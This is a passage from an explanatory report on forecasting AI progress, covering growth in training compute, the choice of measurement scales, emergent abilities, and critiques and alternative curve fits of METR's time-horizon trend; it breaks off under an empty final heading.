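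Other rules gave very different rates from the same database. The growth rates in this table are Epoch's, from 2024.

| Systems included | Window | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable systems | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 |
| Large-scale group, by the 2022 threshold | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7-fold | 6.4 |
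| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's five flagship GPT models | Up to May 2024 | 10.9-fold | 3.5 |

Training compute for language models grew so fast partly because these models started far behind the largest systems in other fields. Once they caught up, around 2020, growth slowed to about the general rate. The growth estimate for the flagship GPT models is nearly the same as OpenAI's estimate from 2018, but it is based on only five data points, so its 90% interval is wide, from 4-fold to 63-fold.

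Epoch left out the two AlphaGo systems because they were unlike most other modern systems. DeepMind trained them by reinforcement learning, and most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That reason was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because companies have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning for language models. A forecaster who leaves out such systems should at least report the trend with and without them, as Epoch did.

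### Five-year projections from 2018

The competing doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. A doubling time of 3.4 months is about 11.5-fold growth a year, 5.7 months is 4.3-fold, 9.9 months is 2.3-fold, and two years is 1.4-fold.

The starting level also matters, and it depends on whether the same outliers are included. If AlphaGo Zero is the starting point, the largest system is at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP at the beginning of 2018. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record holders without the two AlphaGo systems gives about 10²² FLOP at that date. The table extends each growth rate from both levels to the beginning of 2023.

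| Growth per year | Growth over five years | From AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | From the lower line (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold | 205,000-fold | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 4.3-fold | 1,500-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.3-fold | 67-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²³ |
| 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²² |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Extrapolating to that date with a 3.4-month doubling time gives about 100 times this estimate when starting from the lower line, and about 2,000 times when starting from AlphaGo Zero. A two-year doubling time gives far too little compute from either starting point.

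Both 2.3-fold growth from AlphaGo Zero and 4.3-fold growth from the lower line come close to GPT-4's training compute. The slower rate works because it starts from an unusually high point, so the GPT-4 comparison alone doesn't show which description is better. For February 2025, the slower rate gives 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the faster one 3 × 10²⁶. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released that month, used 4.6 × 10²⁶. The faster rate was much closer, which supports treating the AlphaGo systems as outliers.

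This comparison uses hindsight, since the 4.3-fold and 2.3-fold rates come from data up to 2022. A forecaster with only the data available before GPT-3 would have had to choose between widely different growth rates. Epoch AI calculates that from 2010 to June 2020, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable systems and 6.9-fold a year for the top ten.

### Training compute since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The trend covers systems in the top five and amounts to a roughly 10,000-fold increase.

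As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch's records was xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest run grew about 4.3-fold a year. That is a little slower than Epoch's headline rate, probably in part because most language models in early 2020 still used far less training compute than the largest systems.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, still holds the record for known training compute. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's total. A forecaster who compared only known record holders would see no growth since Grok 4, much as Lyzhov saw almost none after AlphaGo Zero.

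There were good reasons to expect a pause. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Companies were short of chips and had found that they could improve models for less compute in the later stages. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

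But the known record may also be out of date. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The number of GPUs isn't enough to calculate total FLOP, which also depends on how long and how efficiently the chips ran. Without estimates for the newest systems, it is hard to tell whether training compute is growing more slowly or companies are disclosing less.

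### The projection that passed US GDP

Lohn and Musser used the 3.4-month doubling time to work out when the trend would become unaffordable. At the prices Google then charged for its AI chips, one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a system would take just over a million petaFLOPS-days to train, at a cost of more than $450 million. The projected cost would pass that of finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and US gross domestic product (GDP) in June 2026.

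Cheaper computing would have delayed this only slightly. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years while demand doubles every 3.4 months, the cost still doubles about every four months. Lohn and Musser found that accounting for falling prices moved the date when the cost would reach GDP from June 2026 to May 2027.

They didn't expect anyone to spend such sums, and meant the calculation to show that the trend had to break within two to three years at the latest. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling couldn't last. They also concluded that future progress would depend more on better algorithms and applications than on using more compute. Yet compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a rate that companies could afford for much longer.

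Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive systems had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost is growing 3.5-fold a year. As of July 2026, a month after the projected crossing, Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a dashboard built on Epoch's data, put the cost of the most expensive known training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That was less than a ten-thousandth of US GDP.

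The choice of trend moves the date at which training becomes unaffordable by more than five years. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably a realistic cost for training GPT-3 in 2020. Starting from that figure, costs that grow 3.5-fold a year would reach $25 trillion, close to US GDP when they wrote, in late 2032. Costs that grow 2.4-fold a year would reach it in early 2038.

### A capability trend fitted to ten GPT models

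Forecasts of AI capability also involve choosing which systems to count. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) project METR's 80% time horizons to the end of 2030. Their chart shows all 32 systems in METR's data up to November 2025, but they fitted the line to only the ten whose names in METR's file contain "gpt", according to their supplementary information.

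This rule selects systems by name, so it doesn't produce a frontier series. It leaves out Anthropic's systems, OpenAI's o1 and o3, and GPT-3, which METR's file apparently lists under another name. It keeps five versions of GPT-4 released within about 14 months, and gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

The fitted doubling time was nevertheless about seven months, almost the same as the 6.8 months that O'Neill and colleagues found with all 32 systems. This is mainly because both fits start with GPT-2 in February 2019 and end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The systems the rule removed lie between those dates, mostly where a point has less effect on the slope. Extending the two rates from November 2025 to the end of 2030 gives horizons that differ by only about 20%.

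Selecting GPT models distorted the trend in training compute much more than the trend in time horizons. Epoch's five flagship models gave more than twice the compute growth rate of the wider frontier. Selecting another company's models could also have changed the result for time horizons. Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023, so a fit to Claude models alone would start at least four years later than the GPT fit, and METR's later windows give much shorter doubling times.

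## Logarithmic and linear scales

Epoch AI describes progress on its capabilities index as a straight line, while METR describes time horizons as growing exponentially. The two accounts nearly agree, and much of the difference between them comes from the vertical axis. When the index launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is within the range of METR's estimates for windows starting in 2023 or 2024.

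### What a straight line means

On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal differences, so a straight line means a quantity rises by the same amount each year. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so a straight line means it grows by the same percentage each year. A time horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 in successive years curves upwards on a linear scale and is straight on a logarithmic one. A horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 3 and 4 is straight on a linear scale but flattens out on a logarithmic one, because its annual growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%.

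Logarithmic scales suit quantities that span a huge range. On a linear chart marked in hours, GPT-2's 2-second horizon would be invisible. Logarithmic scales also make some errors matter less. METR (2026) notes that the slope of its trend is similar whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3. A line drawn from GPT-2 to o3 would have a doubling time of about 165 days with the lower figure and 203 with the higher, a modest change for a sixfold difference in the starting point. But logarithmic scales also make large gaps look small, as with GPT-3's 5.5-fold shortfall on the chart of training compute.

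Percentages need more care. Suppose a system's accuracy on a test rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%.

| Accuracy | Gain (points) | Error rate | Chance of 20 correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 10% | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 5% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 60% |

On a linear scale, progress is slowing, because the second gain is half the first. But the error rate halves each time, so its logarithm falls along a straight line. For someone who needs 20 correct answers in a row, the two improvements are worth about the same if errors are independent. All of these descriptions are accurate, and the best one depends on what the system is for.

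The error rate is a poor guide at the other end of the range. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number of correct answers but barely changes the number of errors. The logit scale treats the two ends alike:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. Halving the error rate adds about 0.7 to the logit near the top of the scale, and doubling the success rate adds about the same near the bottom. The logit is the inverse of the logistic function σ, which appears in the formulas for both time horizons and the ECI.

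If a system's accuracy rises by one logit a year, starting from −4, it goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. On a linear scale, progress seems to speed up as accuracy approaches 50% and slow down afterwards, though the pace in logits is constant.

Logits can mislead when a test's real limits aren't 0 and 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options, so a forecaster should rescale the scores to make 25% count as zero before taking logits. GPT-3's 44% on MMLU then becomes 25%. Faulty questions lower the maximum score, and METR warns that a benchmark with broken or unfair tasks could saturate at 98%. If 2% of the questions have wrong answer keys, true error rates of 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% are measured as roughly 10%, 6%, 4% and 3%, so progress appears to slow even though the true error rate halves each time.

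### How a change of scale alters curvature

Let y be a measured quantity that changes over time, and let z = g(y) be the same quantity on another scale, where g always increases. The order of systems stays the same, because a higher y always gives a higher z. Their speed and acceleration become

dz/dt = g′(y) · dy/dt

d²z/dt² = g′(y) · d²y/dt² + g″(y) · (dy/dt)².

Progress is accelerating when the second derivative of the measure with respect to time is positive. Changing the scale can change the sign of that derivative, because a curved function such as the logarithm adds a term that can outweigh the original acceleration. For example, a quantity that grows as t² accelerates on a linear scale but slows down on a logarithmic one.

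Any smooth, steadily rising series becomes a straight line on some scale, since the scale can be chosen to undo its curve. "Accelerating" therefore has meaning only relative to a scale, and a forecaster who uses the word should name the scale and explain why it matters.

Some findings don't depend on the scale. A year without progress is flat on every scale. A sudden change of pace also shows up after any smooth change of scale, because converting a score y to g(y) multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, g′(y), so their ratio stays the same. In practice, forecasters measure slopes over months or years, so the ratio is only approximately preserved. A scale that combines several tests may also introduce a kink, which is one proposed explanation for the acceleration of 2024.

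Comparisons between benchmarks depend on the scale too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best OSWorld score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2.0% before OpenAI's o3 to 40.7%. OSWorld gained more in percentage points (48 against 39), but FrontierMath gained more in logits (3.5 against 2.1).

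### Emergent abilities

One long-running dispute over scales concerns abilities that language models seem to acquire suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The horizontal axis here is model size, not release date, but forecasters face the same difficulty.

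Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers had created the jumps by choosing harsh metrics. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has L tokens, errors are independent and only a perfect answer counts, then

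accuracy = p^L.

A gentler metric is the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p). For a five-digit answer, the two give the following results.

| Probability of each digit being right | Fully correct answers | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount at each step, while the gain in accuracy grows from 5 points to 26. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in accuracy shrinks instead, because accuracy grows 2.5-fold at the first step and 1.8-fold at the last.

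Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvements. Small test sets also contributed to the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on a 100-question test. With more questions, all four models scored above chance.

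Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported there appeared under two metrics, both of which give full credit or none. The jumps disappeared for the LaMDA family of models under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the correct answer. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by scoring them harshly.

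Later researchers found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares performance on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Performance began to improve markedly once the loss fell below a certain threshold, whether it was measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further exceptions, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench. Under that formula, four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% wouldn't count as emergence.

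Chance can also make progress look smooth or sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared many models of each size, trained on addition, that differed only in their random seed. The seed sets a model's starting state and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump because one model fell in the weak cluster and the next larger one in the strong cluster.

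The most recent of these studies, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), found abrupt gains even in the probability of the correct token. These gains alone don't settle the dispute, since a curve that is steep in probability can be gentle in logits. The study's causal evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on a scale. The researchers intervened on a few attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text, and brought out a capability before it would have arisen naturally. This suggests that some jumps reflect a specific mechanism that the model has only just learned.

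Both sides are therefore partly right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accepts that a threshold can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, and considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds up under different metrics and prompts and a check of the mechanism. Individual skills can also jump while the overall trend stays smooth, because many small skills learned at different times can add up to a smooth curve. A fine-grained metric can give forecasters earlier warning, but they still need the all-or-nothing one, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

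### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best scores each June from 2022 to 2025 on several benchmarks, most notably MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems. Steinhardt reviewed the results up to June 2023 in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The final MATH result below comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

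| Date | Forecast for MATH | Forecast in logits | Best score | Best score in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | – | – | 6.9% | −2.60 |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | – | – |
| End of 2024 | – | – | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | – | – |

Nearly all the progress that the forecasters expected on MATH over four years came in the first year. Google's language model Minerva raised the record to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. The top MMLU score that year was also higher than forecast, at 67.5% against a predicted 57.1%. Performance on a video recognition benchmark was slightly above its forecast, but performance on a test of image recognition under deliberate interference was below.

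On a linear scale, the MATH forecast looked bold. Its yearly gains grew from about 6 percentage points to 21, and Steinhardt was surprised at the time that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. In logits, the forecast was close to a straight line, rising by about 0.7 a year. The linear scale obscured how short the distance from 7% to 50% might be, since in logits it equals the distance from 50% to 93%.

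A better scale wouldn't have made the forecast accurate. The forecasters' line was already nearly straight in logits, but its slope was far too low. Only a few systems had attempted MATH by then, and all scored near the bottom of the range, so there was little evidence for estimating a slope on any scale.

The scale made more difference after 2022. The record rose by 19 points in the year to June 2023 and by 25 points in the next 18 months, or about 17 a year, which looks like a slight slowdown. In logits, progress sped up from 0.8 a year to 1.4. The error rate fell from 50% to 30% in the first period and to 5% in the second.

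The second round of forecasts was better. Steinhardt joined in July 2022, and the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Steinhardt had looked at overall trends and estimated how much specific improvements, such as larger models and better prompting, might add.

Forecasts of 2024 scores on MATH show why the choice of scale matters near 100%. AI experts in a separate tournament gave a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. That is only 2.5 points higher, but a score of 97.5% means half as many errors as a score of 95%. The final score was 94.8%, just below the experts' 95th percentile. The tournament's "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records, had initially put their 95th percentile at 55% because they hadn't anticipated Minerva's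 result.

Forecasters have since done better still. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. But on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

### Whether METR's method builds in an exponential

METR's formula uses the logarithm of task length. In December 2025 one critic argued that this makes the exponential trend in time horizons almost a tautology, so that a system solving one more task will nearly always appear to continue it. As evidence, the critic recovered the trend using only the overall share of tasks each system had solved.

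The critic also argued that companies could easily game the measure, even by accident. Progress in 2025 was mostly between horizons of one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of these tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, areas in which companies were already training their systems.

The first argument is partly right. If a suite's tasks were spread evenly over 16 doublings of length, from one second to about 18 hours, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks. Each extra 6% that a system solved would then double its horizon. METR's suite works roughly this way, so a steady rise in the share of tasks solved produces exponential growth in the horizon.

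But the formula doesn't make the share rise steadily over time. If the best systems solved no new tasks for a year, the horizon would stay flat. The spacing of the tasks doesn't produce the trend either. If METR had spread its tasks evenly in minutes, systems would still have begun to fail at about the same lengths, so the horizons would have been similar, though the share of tasks solved would have risen along a different curve.

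The logistic curve matters little too. A METR employee replied to a critic that many other curves give the same exponential trend. Another reader estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length and found wider intervals but a similar trend. The critic then moved towards the view that the curve wasn't important, but still worried about the choice of tasks.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) supports both conclusions. Eleven other ways of fitting success against task length changed the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, and generally changed other systems' estimates less. A factor of 1.5 is about 0.6 of a doubling, while the time horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6.

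The choice of tasks had a larger effect on the newest system. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most other systems' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised them. The result shows that a few tasks can move the last point on the chart a long way, but it doesn't establish gaming.

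### Equal ratios and unequal steps

Exponential growth in time horizons can be real even if some doublings are much easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian examined this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f that can rise or stay level but never fall:

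logit(p) = α − β · f(log₂ L).

Here p is the chance of success, L is the human time and α is the system's ability. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI, and both f and β are the same for all systems. A system's 50% horizon is the value of L at which f(log₂ L) equals α / β. The flatter f is near that point, the more a given gain in ability lengthens the horizon.

The fitted curve is nearly flat over the easy range from 2 to 30 minutes, so equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart don't always represent equal gains in ability.

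Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities between related tasks. If only task length mattered, repeated attempts by one system at one task should all have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%.

Each of the two versions was fitted to four fifths of the task families and used to predict the results on the rest. Both did better than a standard straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction hardly changes the starting point for a forecast made today.

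They don't dispute the exponential growth, which they describe as "entirely empirical". They question what a given increase represents, which becomes more uncertain beyond the longest tasks in the data, at about 30 hours. They see no reason why the curve should stay straight there. Horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in ability if the curve became flat again, or stall while ability kept rising if it became steeper.

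The time a task takes humans is a weaker guide to its difficulty for AI in some fields other than software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding. Where time horizons can be measured, they may still differ greatly between fields. METR reports horizons for visual computer use that are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

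After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, α, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). They matched the pair's own corrected horizons less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its task suite even where the number of minutes is misleading.

### The case against meaningful intervals

In August 2026 another critic argued more broadly that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree does in Celsius. Exam marks don't have this property. Someone who scores 60% may well be better at maths than someone who scores 40%, but isn't 50% better.

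According to the critic, more elaborate measures have the same problem. The ECI's units depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, and other curves could fit the data about as well. Time horizons have natural units, such as minutes, but the time people need probably grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A steady gain in ability would then appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

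The critic's best example compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the ten weeks between them would have brought more progress than all of AI history up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is a more believable 1.3 doublings.

This is a strong argument against treating minutes as an amount of capability. Nguyen and Fithian support it with their finding that difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range. Minutes also don't translate directly into usefulness. METR cautions that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, since a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways.

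The argument is weaker when used against any measurement of the pace of progress. The critic concedes that another choice of curve would largely preserve the broad shape of the ECI trend. METR's logarithmic trend also held when Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between time and difficulty to curve. They used the same tasks and kept the logistic function, so their result isn't independent confirmation, but it limits how much of the trend could come from the straight-line assumption.

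In the formula with a shared β, a unit of ability also has a definite meaning, because each additional unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The critic accepts this for a suitable set of tasks but objects that the unit measures success on the test, which may not be proportional to capability in general. This objection is sound, and it rules out statements such as "AI has become twice as capable", but not statements about how quickly the odds of success on METR's tasks have risen.

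Forecasters can also compare scales by how well they predict. A straight line in minutes from GPT-2 in February 2019 to o3 in April 2025 gives a horizon of about 2 hours for February 2026. A straight line in the logarithm of minutes gives a little over 5 hours. Both are well below the roughly 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6, but the logarithmic forecast is closer. This is a reason to extrapolate horizons on a logarithmic scale, even if a doubling doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of capability.

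## Exponential, S-shaped and faster-than-exponential curves

A forecaster who extrapolates horizons on a logarithmic scale must still decide whether the line will stay straight. One group of researchers used METR's data to argue that horizons might soon level off. Another gave 40 to 45% odds to a curve that reaches infinity around the end of 2028.

### Three formulas

Let H be the time horizon and t the time in years, with t = 0 today.

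- Exponential: H = H₀ · e^(rt)
- Logistic: H = K / (1 + C · e^(−rt))
- Hyperbolic: H = H₀ / (1 − t/t*)^k

An exponential curve grows at a constant rate r. A logistic curve is S-shaped and approaches a ceiling K, and C sets how far below the ceiling it is today. Its growth rate is r(1 − H/K), which starts near r and shrinks towards zero. On a linear scale, the curve steepens until H reaches K/2, its inflection point, and then flattens. A hyperbolic curve grows at the rate k/(t* − t), which rises without limit as t approaches t*, the date at which H becomes infinite. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential is a straight line, the logistic bends down throughout and the hyperbola bends up.

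The next table uses three invented curves that nearly match for past dates. Their values in minutes are 60 · 4^t, 600 / (1 + 9.53 · e^(−1.42t)) and 66 / (1 − t/4)^7.43.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| −2 | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| −1 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0 | 57 minutes | 60 minutes | 66 minutes |
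| 1 | 3.0 hours | 4 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 2 | 6.4 hours | 16 hours | 190 hours |
| 3 | 8.8 hours | 64 hours | 33,000 hours |
| 4 | 9.7 hours | 256 hours | infinite |

In the four rows up to today, the logistic and hyperbolic values are within about 16% of the exponential ones. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR put the usual error in a system's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, so real data of this kind couldn't distinguish the three curves. Two years after today, the highest forecast is 30 times the lowest.

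### Why early data say little about a ceiling

Let E be the exponential that a logistic curve follows at the start, E = (K/C) · e^(rt). The logistic formula then becomes

H = E / (1 + E/K).

When E is 5% of the ceiling K, the logistic curve is only about 5% below the exponential. If today's horizon is one hour, a ceiling of 20 hours lowers the curve by about 5% and a ceiling of 2,000 hours lowers it by 0.05%. A forecaster would need measurements accurate to a few per cent to tell these ceilings apart. Even at the inflection point, where E equals K, the logistic curve is still half as high as the exponential. Measuring several systems gives more information than measuring one, but the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate r from the same points, and a slightly higher r can hide the start of a slowdown.

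### METR's comparison of curves

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of METR's paper, compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits to the horizons of 12 frontier systems. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, and the other two fitted poorly.

They also considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. The ordinary exponential is a special case of this curve, so the double exponential can always fit at least as well. But they thought that with only 12 data points, the extra parameters were more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast.

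They objected to a logistic curve because the data showed no sign of levelling off. Without such a sign, they considered it "essentially impossible to predict" when a plateau would come, if ever. METR adds that small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

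### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025), and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. They said this contradicted METR, which they said had found an inflection point far in the future, but METR's paper gives no such date, only its reasons for not fitting a logistic curve.

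Their main proposal splits a system's horizon into two parts:

H = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · q(t)).

Here b is the base model's ability, which comes from pretraining and other training that doesn't teach reasoning, and q is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for systems without it. Both follow logistic curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. The parts multiply because reasoning amplifies what a base model can already do.

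On this account, larger models and more data drove growth until scaling became too expensive. Reasoning models then arrived in September 2024 and kept total ability rising. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues also consider a simplified version, in which capability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. They prove that the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and hardly at all after that. A series of separate technologies can therefore look like one long exponential while new ones keep arriving.

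They judged each curve by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the curve's horizon and METR's estimate. The square root of this error gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
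| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The two logistic models score best, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them, and their two-part models have more parameters than METR's. METR's procedure also minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the single logistic minimised errors in minutes, which the table reports.

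The last difference matters a great deal because it makes the sum of squared errors depend almost entirely on the newest systems. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225 to the sum, while putting GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of 2 adds only 0.09. A logistic curve that passes through 56 minutes in February 2025 and has its inflection point at about 100 minutes that June would put GPT-2's horizon below a thousandth of a second, but this error of more than a thousandfold would barely affect the sum.

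### The plateau against later systems

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The record systems released just before and just after 6 June 2025, o3 in April and Grok 4 in July, had horizons of 92 and 110 minutes, so the single logistic implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. METR had already published a higher estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes, seven weeks before the date on the paper. That estimate, from December 2025, had a 95% interval starting at 109 minutes, so it didn't rule out the ceiling on its own. The interval for Opus 4.6, published later in February 2026, started at 5.3 hours and did rule it out.

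The two-part model allows more growth. METR's seven-month trend gives a horizon of five or six hours in July 2026, when the two forecasts diverge. In the model, reasoning is by then about halfway to its ceiling and base ability has largely levelled off, so the horizon can at most roughly double again, to about 10 or 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by February. By November, according to Faisal, the best systems had a horizon of about a working week. For the predicted plateau to be right, the estimated human times behind that figure would have to be about four times too long.

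METR's exponential curve, which doubles every seven months, was also too low, since it implied a time horizon of about eight hours by November.

This result is stronger evidence against the dates of the plateau than against the idea of successive technologies. Ge and colleagues said that growth would continue if another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrived, and one could explain 2026 by adding a third logistic curve. But their fit can't predict when a new component will appear. In their simplified version, which has a fixed list of components, the growth rate can only fall, so the faster growth since 2024 requires a new component in the product, as reasoning is in the fitted model.

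Growth may also level off in only some kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR's November results showed continued exponential progress where success is easy to check and weaker performance where work requires judgement. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results on work requiring judgement measure performance at only one point in time, so they can't show whether progress on such work has slowed.

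### Doublings that get faster

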